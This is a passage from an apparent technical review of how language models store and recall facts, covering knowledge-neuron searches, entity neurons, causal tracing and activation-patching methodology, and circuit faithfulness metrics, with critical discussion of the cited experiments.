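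Neuron 1094 in layer 9 was a knowledge neuron for every pair with "these" or "those" (layers and neurons are both counted from zero). Neuron 2096 in layer 10 was one for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Neither was a knowledge neuron for pairs of the opposite grammatical number.

Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely in front of plural nouns and most singular words more likely. The probabilities of words that go with either number changed little. The effect extended to "two", "both" and "several", although the search had used only the four words above. Switching off the singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect in the other direction.

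But the neuron doesn't follow the rules of grammar exactly. Switching it off also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered rioting" is correct English, but "scattered" mostly occurs with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward layers hold these patterns rather than knowledge.

Grammar was as localised as facts by the measures of the original search, and the neurons for both were in the topmost layers. Niu and colleagues kept only the neurons shared by a minimum percentage of prompts. To end up with two to five neurons, they had to set this threshold at 62% to 78% in six agreement tests and at about 52% to 81% for a selection of PARAREL relations. They also measured how similar the scores of all neurons were across prompts, which requires no threshold, and the values for grammar and facts again fell in the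 same range.

This undermines any argument from "the search found a few neurons" to "the model keeps the fact there". The search will find a few neurons for anything that consistently raises the probability of a particular word at the blank. This doesn't show that facts and grammar work in the same way, because the search covers only the last steps before the prediction, where we would expect both to involve similar neurons.

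### Changed probabilities and changed answers

Niu and colleagues then counted how often the intervention changed BERT's answers. In one agreement test, BERT preferred the correct word in 100% of the sentence pairs before the intervention and in 94.8% afterwards. This 5.2-point drop was the largest in the four tests they list, and the others were between 2.0 and 2.7 points. For facts, they cite other researchers' evaluation of two newer models, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.

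The low rates have different causes. BERT rarely made agreement errors even before the neurons were changed, so it probably scored the correct word well above the wrong one, and a neuron can contribute a good deal to that difference without being able to reverse it. Editing a fact is harder because the edit must make one particular new answer rank first as well as lower the old one. In their own editing test, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's. The old answer lost first place in 48.5% of cases, but the intended answer ranked first in only 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons never produced the new answer. Knowledge-neuron edits also performed poorly in the benchmark that Meng and colleagues built for rank-one editing.

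Knowledge neurons can affect answers much more when the question is harder. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) used questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice. The model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and then who chairs General Motors. The researchers found the knowledge neurons for each fact separately, then switched off both groups on questions the model had answered correctly.

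| Model | Correct answers lost, knowledge neurons off | Correct answers lost, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 64% | 26% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 92% | 4% |

Strengthening the neurons also corrected 31% to 38% of the wrong answers. Strengthening random neurons corrected about 1% to 3% in two of the models, but 18% in LLaMA2-7B, so not all of the gain there comes from the choice of neurons. These results show that knowledge neurons can do more than shift probabilities slightly, but not that the neurons are specific to the two facts, because neurons that help with any question about companies would also do better than random ones.

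### Influence and storage

A neuron can strongly influence an answer without holding any information about which answer is correct. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit of "the" on every prompt. When the prompt asks for the capital of France, the rest of the network gives "Paris" a logit of 5 and "the" a logit of 4. If these are the only two candidates, "Paris" has a probability of 0.27 with the neuron on and 0.73 with it off. The neuron would have the same effect on "Berlin" when the prompt is about Germany, so it strongly affects whether the model names a capital but doesn't connect France with Paris.

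Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that the knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, do not store particular facts. Balogh used integrated gradients to score that layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, though the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". If these neurons stored particular facts, the top neurons should have differed from prompt to prompt.

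Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh attributes the increase to these neurons pushing the prediction towards function words such as "the" and "in", which compete with an answer that attention has already brought into the residual stream.

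By the formula above, switching off a neuron with a positive score should make the answer less likely, so the rise is still puzzling. The ranking may have used the scores' absolute values, or the 20 neurons may have a different effect together than they do one at a time.

Balogh also ran a more direct test of storage, copying the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another. If the neurons carried the fact, the first country's capital should have become more likely, but its probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points in each of the five country pairs tested. Five pairs is a very small sample, and Balogh presents the result only as an illustration.

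Balogh leaves open whether the same holds for BERT, and there is a reason to doubt it. The original search compares different wordings of a fact, which removes neurons that depend on the wording but wouldn't remove a neuron that scores highly on every prompt. If BERT's knowledge neurons were mostly of this second kind, facts with different relations would share many of them, but they share almost none. The last layer is also unusual. Balogh found no similar group of general-purpose neurons in any other layer of GPT-2 Small, and accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model may well promote correct answers.

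### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that activate them

The neurons that raise the answer's score depend on earlier neurons to activate them. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, searched for both kinds in GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, calling the first "value neurons" and the second "query neurons". They found value neurons by adding each neuron's output to the residual stream, applying the final matrix, and measuring how much the answer's log probability rose. They found query neurons by taking the dot product of an earlier neuron's output vector with a value neuron's input vector. A large dot product means that the earlier neuron helps activate the value neuron.

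The writers were in the deep layers. Setting the ten strongest feed-forward writers to zero lowered the answer's probability from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Zeroing 300 writers, 200 of them in attention heads, lowered it by more than 99% in both models. Zeroing 1,000 activators in the lower feed-forward layers lowered it by 95%, although most of their output vectors have no recognisable connection to the answer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by about 1% or less.

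This helps explain why different searches place a fact at different depths. A search that selects neurons by their direct effect on the answer will mostly find those in deep layers, and it can miss earlier neurons that matter just as much. But it isn't clear that either group stores the fact. Yu and Ananiadou also selected the neurons separately for each sentence, and switching off 1,000 neurons chosen this way could disrupt the model's processing of that sentence in ways that have little to do with one fact.

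### One neuron for one entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, studied an earlier point in the process, the name of the subject. They looked for neurons that respond to one particular person, place or work, whatever else the prompt says. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

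For each entity, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation by subtracting the neuron's average on 399 general prompts and dividing by its standard deviation there. If z is the standardised activation, the stability score is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

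with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The score thus favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. The candidate for each entity is the neuron with the highest score in the whole model.

For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the candidate neuron was in layers 0 to 5. Dai and colleagues' findings appear to be the opposite, but they searched at the blank for neurons that raise the probability of an answer, while this search was at the name, for neurons that stay active across many questions.

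A neuron can have a good stability score even if it also responds to other entities, and some candidates do. The search picked the same neuron for Japan and the Empire of Japan, for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. It reads activations at the last word of a name, which is the same within each pair, so these neurons may respond to the word rather than the entity. That can't explain every candidate, because most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct name, as did "FBI" and its long form, and "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per entity to find the neurons, so the standard deviation is a rough estimate.

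To test whether the model relies on a candidate neuron, they multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. When they multiplied the activation of Obama's neuron by −3, a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required a substantial loss of recall for the right entity without a general breakdown.

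Multiplying by −3 removes the neuron's normal contribution and also pushes the stream in the opposite direction. If the neuron normally adds av to the stream, it now adds −3av, so the total change is four times as large as that from setting it to zero. The test establishes that the neuron can selectively disrupt what the model recalls about Obama, but not that the neuron is necessary for that recall.

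The second test was for sufficiency. Yona and colleagues replaced the name with an X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and tried to supply the missing entity by activating its neuron. They first set the internal values at X to an average over many entities, then changed the chosen neuron's value. They counted an attempt as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The test covered 109 questions that the model could answer by this standard when the name was present.

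Activating the right neuron succeeded on 63.3% of the questions. The average vector alone succeeded on 1.8%, as did activating another entity's neuron, so neither the average vector nor the lenient standard explains the result. But the neuron is sufficient only with that vector, which already marks X as some entity. The strength of the activation also helped. For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths and kept the best one. A strength of 1 moved the neuron as far from its average as reading the name does, and the highest strength moved it 200 times as far. Using a single strength for all entities would probably have given a lower figure.

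The results were weaker in most of the other models. Nearly all the same neurons appeared in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, where 123 passed the suppression test. For models from other families, the table shows how many of the 200 entities passed each test. The second test activated up to five neurons per entity, and an entity passed if the answer's probability reached at least 30% of its value with the name present and beat both controls.

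| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing an entity's neuron also affected recall about the entity used for comparison. The newer Qwen3-8B also had candidate neurons in its early layers, but their effects were weaker than in Qwen2.5-7B. It therefore seems that an entity can have its own neuron in a transformer, and that this happens often in one family of models but is not the general rule.

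Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron for Obama need not contain the facts about him. It has one fixed output vector, yet it helps the model answer very different questions about him. Yona and colleagues interpret it as an access point that identifies the entity so that other parts of the network can supply the requested fact.

### Redundancy, joint effects and selectivity

Suppressing one neuron at a time can fail to show where a fact is stored if another neuron can supply the same fact. Chen and colleagues looked for such cases in multilingual and English-only versions of BERT and GPT-2-style models. From a fact's knowledge neurons, they first picked those whose suppression hardly changed the answer's probability. They then suppressed these neurons in pairs and kept the pairs for which the probability dropped sharply. They call such neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different parts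 that can do the same job, and conclude that both neurons in a pair store the same fact.

The test doesn't quite establish redundancy. In example A, the answer also changes only when the two strongest neurons are both removed, yet neither is a copy of the other, and their contributions add up. To show redundancy, the drop from removing both neurons would have to be clearly larger than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Whether the pairs meet this condition depends on how far apart the thresholds for a small drop and a large drop are.

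The search for pairs also starts from neurons that already have high attribution scores. A neuron that is normally quiet and becomes active only when another fails would have a low score, so the search would miss it. Testing all combinations isn't practical, since BERT-base alone has about 680 million pairs of neurons, and larger groups may matter as well. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extended the idea to sets of more than two neurons that can each express the same fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found backups at a larger scale, with most of the tested facts retrievable through more than one set of layers. A small effect from switching off one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has nothing to do with the fact.

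Single-neuron tests are better than tests of whole modules at showing selectivity. Removing the output of a feed-forward layer removes what all its neurons contribute, including those that serve other facts, grammar or a whole skill. If recall of Obama's wife then gets worse, one can't tell whether part of the layer is devoted to Obama. If changing one neuron makes answers about Obama worse but not answers about Trump, that is evidence of such a part.

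The strength of that evidence depends on the comparison. Trump is a good choice because the two men have so much in common, including nationality and former office, so a neuron for American presidents in general would have affected both. Many of the other experiments use random neurons for comparison, which is a much weaker control because most neurons have almost no effect on any given answer.

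## Restoring the output of whole modules

Switching off a neuron shows what the model loses without it. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced, starts with a model that no longer produces the correct answer and tests which internal values bring that answer back. These values are whole vectors rather than the activations of single neurons.

### Three runs of one prompt

GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times.

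In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher records the residual stream at every token after every layer, and the output of every module.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the tokens in "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the model's token vectors, so it removes most of the information in the name. The words "is in downtown" are intact, so the model can still predict a city, but it no longer has the information it needs to identify that city as Seattle.

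In the restored run, the name is noisy again, but the researcher overwrites the stream at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual. If the researcher restores the last token of "Needle" after layer 15, later layers at that token start from a clean vector, and attention can carry its information to the tokens that follow.

Let P be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(h) its probability when the value h is restored. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of h are

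TE = P − P\*

IE = P\*(h) − P\*

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.30 in the restored run. Then TE is 0.55 and IE is 0.25, so restoring the value recovers 45% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring a clean value helps. A seven-token prompt needs 336 such runs in GPT-2 XL, and Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise.

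### The traces of GPT-2 XL

They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and the paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The best single place to restore the stream was the last token of the subject, after layer 15, with an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. One vector thus recovers nearly half of the loss. (The appendix gives a probability of 15.0% after this restoration, which would make the effect only 6.5 points.)

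Restoring the stream at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there. The effect at the subject was the new finding. In a GPT model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it, so the vector at the end of "Space Needle" is the same whatever follows. Information that leads to "Seattle" is available there before the model processes "is in downtown".

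Restoring a clean stream restores everything that earlier layers have added, so it can't show whether an effect comes from feed-forward layers or attention. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of each kind of module separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs raised the probability of the answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention had its largest effect at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its output raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%.

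Each module result measures the joint effect of restoring the feed-forward or attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers, from four below the layer named in the plot to five above it. The researchers grouped the layers because, according to the appendix, restoring one output at a time had "generally negligible effects". At the feed-forward peak, centred on layer 17, restoring ten outputs, a fifth of all the feed-forward layers in the model, recovers about a third of the lost probability.

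Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these traces that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a vector that identifies the subject and add information about the subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers would then copy the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Restoring ten layers at a time can't test this conjecture, because the result would look much the same if each fact were stored in its own particular layer.

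There are also exceptions to the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". In both cases the first word identifies the company and the last could belong to many names, which may explain why the first token was decisive.

### Freezing the feed-forward layers

Meng and colleagues also tested whether a restored value affects the answer through later feed-forward layers. When the stream at the subject's last token is restored to its clean value after layer 5, the later feed-forward layers at that token normally respond to the clean vector. In this test, the researchers held those layers' outputs at their values from the corrupted run, so any remaining effect must have reached the answer by another path.

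Clean values in the lowest layers lost their effect under this treatment, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. The researchers saw no similar transition when they froze attention instead. This is stronger evidence for the role of feed-forward layers than restoration alone, because it suggests that the early vector identifies the subject but helps produce the answer only after feed-forward layers have processed it.

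The test freezes every later feed-forward layer at that token, so it still measures the effect of many layers together. The layers computed their frozen outputs from a noisy name, so these outputs may push the prediction towards wrong answers. Part of the lost effect could come from that push rather than from losing the layers' help.

### Comparison with gradients

The search for knowledge neurons used integrated gradients to score individual activations. Meng and colleagues applied the same technique to whole vectors, computing a score for every hidden state and module output and plotting its size. The maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle feed-forward layers. The researchers concluded that causal tracing gives a better picture of the overall computation.

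The comparison was somewhat uneven because it set gradient scores for single layers beside restorations of ten layers, on individual prompts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, made a more even comparison. They multiplied each feed-forward output by its gradient, averaged the sizes of the results over many facts and combined them over the same ten-layer windows that they used for tracing. The gradient and tracing rankings of the windows agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 in the two models tested. Setting the feed-forward outputs in each window to zero gave nearly the same ranking. Their gradient score was simpler than integrated gradients, and their models were diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Even so, much of the scatter in the original maps may have come from looking at one layer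 and one prompt at a time.

### Noise or a different subject

The noisy vectors in causal tracing are unlike anything the model was trained on. Replacing the subject with another of the same kind avoids this problem, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Restoring a value from the Eiffel Tower prompt should then move the answer from "Rome" back towards "Paris".

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of corruption, noise and swapped subjects, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored windows of feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable when subjects were swapped. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

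Why noise gives the higher peak for facts is not settled. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. With noise added to the second "John", they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the earlier heads that normally direct their attention fully recovered the prediction after a name swap, but only about half recovered it after noise.

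Swapping the subject and adding noise also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum still gives the model a famous European landmark, so restoring a value helps only if that value distinguishes one landmark from the other. Noise also removes the information that the subject is a famous landmark in Europe, and restoring that information alone may make "Paris" more likely. Swapping the subject is therefore a better test of knowledge about the particular fact, but it also introduces evidence for a rival answer, which the restored output has to overcome.

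Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, but they don't claim that the peaks found with noise aren't real. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping the numbers instead gave the sharper peaks, up to four times as sharp as those from noise.

The result also depends on which tokens are corrupted. *PRISM Edit* (2026) studied facts that change over time and added noise to either the subject or the time expression. In both GPT-J and LLaMA-3, the effects appeared in earlier layers when the noise was added to the time expression. Causal tracing tracks the information that the corruption removed, so a prompt that depends on two pieces of information can have two traces.

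### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured effects as changes in the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda also used the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer for the swapped-in subject. Probability exaggerates the contrast between strong and weak effects when corruption has pushed the probability of the correct answer close to zero.

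Suppose there are only two candidate answers and the correct one is 4 logits behind, which gives it a probability of 0.02. Restoring a value at the last subject token adds 4 logits, and restoring one at an earlier token adds 2. The first restoration raises the probability to 0.50 and the second raises it to 0.12, so the first has almost five times the effect when measured by probability but only twice the effect when measured by logit difference.

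Zhang and Nanda found this kind of contrast in GPT-2 XL. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have more effect in total than the last token. The claim that the model recalls facts at the end of the subject's name therefore depends partly on how one measures recall. The other three comparisons still support it, since the last token has more effect in each, but the difference can be small.

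Measuring probability can also hide modules that push the model away from the correct answer. If the corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 0.03, restoring such a module can lower it by at most 0.03, however strong the module's effect. Logits have no lower bound, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference.

### One layer or a window

Restoring ten layers together would be harmless if their effects added up. Zhang and Nanda tested this by restoring each feed-forward output of GPT-2 XL separately, adding the effects of neighbouring layers, and comparing the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original experiments, the peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and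 1.59 times for ten. Across the other combinations of corruption and measure, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed one. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak in the middle of the model, or none.

For two layers A and B, let Y be the outcome with nothing restored, Y(A) and Y(B) the outcomes with one layer restored, and Y(A,B) the outcome with both. Then

Y(A,B) − Y = [Y(A) − Y] + [Y(B) − Y] + I

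where I = Y(A,B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y is the interaction. Studying the effect of corrupting components in a clean run, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version for any number of components, with a separate term for every group of two or more. A window of ten layers has 1,013 such groups, and measuring the layers one at a time reveals none of their interactions.

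The simplest way an interaction can arise is through the conversion from logits to probabilities. If the correct answer is again 4 logits behind and each of two layers adds 2 logits, restoring either one raises the answer's probability by 0.10. Restoring both raises it by 0.48, more than twice the 0.20 that the two separate gains add up to, even though the layers' contributions to the logits are additive.

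Later neurons can have a similar effect. If a neuron becomes active only when its input exceeds 3, and two earlier layers each add 2 to this input, neither layer can activate the neuron alone, but together they can. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window of layers may jointly perform an important step in this way.

They also suggest that restoring a window of layers blocks corrupted information. If only layer 15 is restored, the feed-forward layers just above it still receive partly noisy input and may add misleading vectors. Restoring layers 15 to 19 replaces those vectors with clean ones.

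The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If a clean output from layer 15 helps only by leading layer 16 to produce its own clean output, restoring either layer or both gives the same benefit, but the sum counts it twice. The excess that Zhang and Nanda measured is therefore what remains after any such overlap is subtracted.

When restoring a window of layers recovers the answer, that is good evidence that those layers can recover it together, but we can infer little about any one layer from the height of the peak. Zhang and Nanda advise testing single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small, as they are for facts in GPT-2 XL.

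Interactions with the rest of the model matter even when one restores a single component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared putting a clean value into a corrupted run, as causal tracing does, with putting a corrupted value into a clean run. The two effects differ by exactly the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. The two methods ranked attention heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) on a task where the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, on the task with John and Mary, replacing the names with unrelated ones reduced the correlation to 0.15.

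They also prove an upper bound on the interaction, which shrinks as the clean and corrupted values get closer. Smaller noise should therefore make causal tracing easier to interpret. But Meng and colleagues found that much smaller noise barely lowers the probability of the answer, so there is little for a restoration to recover.

### Differences between model families

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts per experiment. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring feed-forward outputs in the early layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect than restoring feed-forward outputs.

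The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so it is not an independent example. DeepSeek's version of a LLaMA model showed no clear contribution from attention at that token, so the pattern follows the original model. The pattern also persists when the subject is a single token, so names that span several tokens don't explain it.

Choe and colleagues got a different result from a freezing test. They kept the layers where the effects were most concentrated fixed at their corrupted values and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

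| Model | Effect lost, attention frozen | Effect lost, feed-forward frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, feed-forward layers matter more than attention layers in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token to zero. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, blocking early attention sharply reduced how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were related to the subject. This measure counts any token associated with the subject, so it is less specific than the probability of one correct answer.

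The results may not conflict, because early attention could supply something the feed-forward layers need to retrieve the fact. Restoring the attention output would then improve recall and blocking it would impair recall, but freezing the feed-forward layers would still remove most of the benefit of restoring it. If so, the Qwen results show that attention is important for recall, but not that it stores the facts.

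The division between families is also less clear than results from the four main models suggest. Early attention contributed substantially in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Both feed-forward and attention outputs mattered across the larger Qwen models. Park and Jo similarly found that early feed-forward layers had the main effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and attention had a secondary one.

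Park and Jo also traced facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Their early peak was in the same place as in LLaMA and Qwen, but weaker. For the facts each model was most confident about, restoring the output at the best place recovered 86% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 77% in Qwen, compared with 31% in LLaDA and 53% in Dream. The gap remained when they compared facts predicted with similar confidence. They concluded that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

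Early feed-forward layers can also carry most of the effect in LLaDA, if one restores enough of them. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masked the subject instead of adding noise, then restored the feed-forward outputs at all of the subject's tokens. Restoring the first nine layers had 95% of the effect of restoring every layer, while restoring eight late layers had only 21%.

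### The same fact in different words

If causal tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, asking about the fact differently shouldn't change which layer it finds. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026), which presents a tool for exploring such methods, tests this with a few prompts in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Layer with the peak |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
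| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

These cases are hand-picked, and all the peaks lie in the same broad region. A shift of four layers is not large for a method that often restores ten at a time. Benz and colleagues conclude only that causal tracing may be unsuitable for picking out a single layer. That is still a problem for anyone who uses the peak to choose which layer to edit, as is the separate finding that the traced layer is a poor guide to where edits succeed.

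The Eiffel Tower prompts with peaks at layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL processes each token without using later text, so the clean values at "Tower" are identical in the two prompts at every layer, and the model retrieves any information about the tower at that token in the same layers. The difference between the peaks must therefore come from how the model uses the restored value when it processes the rest of the prompt, or from chance differences in the noise. A peak marks the layer where restoring a clean vector helps most with one particular question, which need not be the layer that added the answer.

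The Space Needle prompts show how other words in a prompt can affect the results. When Benz and colleagues converted the stream into a ranking of words after each layer, "Seattle" was already among the top ten by layer 2 or 3. It no longer appeared that early when they reworded the prompt so that "downtown" came well before the end. The early appearance probably came from an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", not from the Space Needle.

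*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) traced prompts that call for the current year and found no layer or token position that mattered consistently across four types of prompt. A model may have no fixed subject from which to retrieve the year, whereas for a building's location the subject is the building.

### Inside a restored module

If restoring the feed-forward outputs at "Needle" brings back "Seattle", those outputs carry information that the rest of the model can turn into the answer. This result does not show how many neurons produced the information. In the earlier example with two neurons, the layer's output was (0, 3). A single neuron with the output vector (0, 3) and an activation of 1 would produce the same output, so restoring that output would have the same effect.

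In mixture-of-experts models, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Researchers can therefore restore the contributions of experts as well as the output of a whole layer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, starting with the whole layer. They restored both at the last token of the prompt, so the results concern the final steps before the answer, not the processing of the subject.

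In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring layer 44 raised the logit of the true answer relative to a false one by 0.90 on average. One expert accounted for 0.46 of this, far more than the other active experts typically did. Copying this expert's contribution from a prompt about a different fact gave no benefit. Restoring the expert never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

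Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts, gave a different result. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the expert that looked most promising in the initial search contributed only 0.10. The two selected experts together did better than other pairs, but that expert showed no special role by itself. Restoring a whole layer can therefore succeed with quite different arrangements inside the layer. Even the expert in Qwen3 is a network of many neurons, so its effect doesn't identify a single neuron.

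Restoring a feed-forward layer's output also doesn't show whether its weights store the fact. The output depends on both the weights and the input, and the clean output was computed from a clean input. Suppose an earlier layer has already added "Seattle" to the stream, and a later layer strengthens whatever city is represented there. Restoring the later layer's output would bring back "Seattle", even though that layer's weights contain nothing about the Space Needle.

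In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem by copying weights instead of activations. They gave the same input to a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions, and copied the weights of individual neurons and attention heads from the trained model into the base model. If this recovers part of the trained model's internal response, the copied weights must contribute something that training added. The likely sources of these additions were in shallow layers, and attention heads in the middle of the model mainly collected and passed on their signals, so an important activation can be some distance from the weights that made it possible.

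This experiment was about instruction following, and the same separation may not hold for facts. Applying the method to the location of the Space Needle would require a second copy of the model that had never learned that fact.

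## The same behaviour traced in neurons and in summed outputs

Restoring a feed-forward layer's output can bring back an answer without showing how many neurons produced it. Tracing the same behaviour twice in one model, once in single neurons and once in the summed output m, can show this. Arora and colleagues did so in Llama 3.1 8B and needed about 100 times fewer units with neuron activations than with coordinates of m. Earlier studies that compared neurons with learned features had used the coordinates of m as their "neurons" and concluded that neurons are a poor unit.

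### Measuring a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour. To find one, Arora and colleagues score every unit for its influence on the behaviour and keep the k highest-scoring units as the circuit. The same neuron at two different words counts as two units.

Let D be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. D(all) is its value in the intact model, and D(none) its value when every unit takes its average activation. D(circuit) is the value when only the circuit's units keep their own activations, and D(rest) the value when only the other units do. Then

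faithfulness = [D(circuit) − D(none)] / [D(all) − D(none)]

completeness = [D(rest) − D(none)] / [D(all) − D(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name. If the four values are 5, 1, 4.6 and 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only A then has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Completeness is also 1, because B still works when A is removed, and this score shows that the circuit has left something out.

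The set-up helps keep circuits small. When the units are neurons, attention layers are never removed, so they keep working. Neurons outside the circuit are set to their average activations. If the averages come from similar sentences, these neurons still supply what the sentences have in common, such as the information that a verb is expected. The circuit then only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues also tried setting the units outside the circuit to zero, and neuron activations again gave the smallest circuits.

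### Subject-verb agreement

The main benchmark has four kinds of sentence, each paired with a version that requires the other verb form.

| Sentence | Verb | Changed sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
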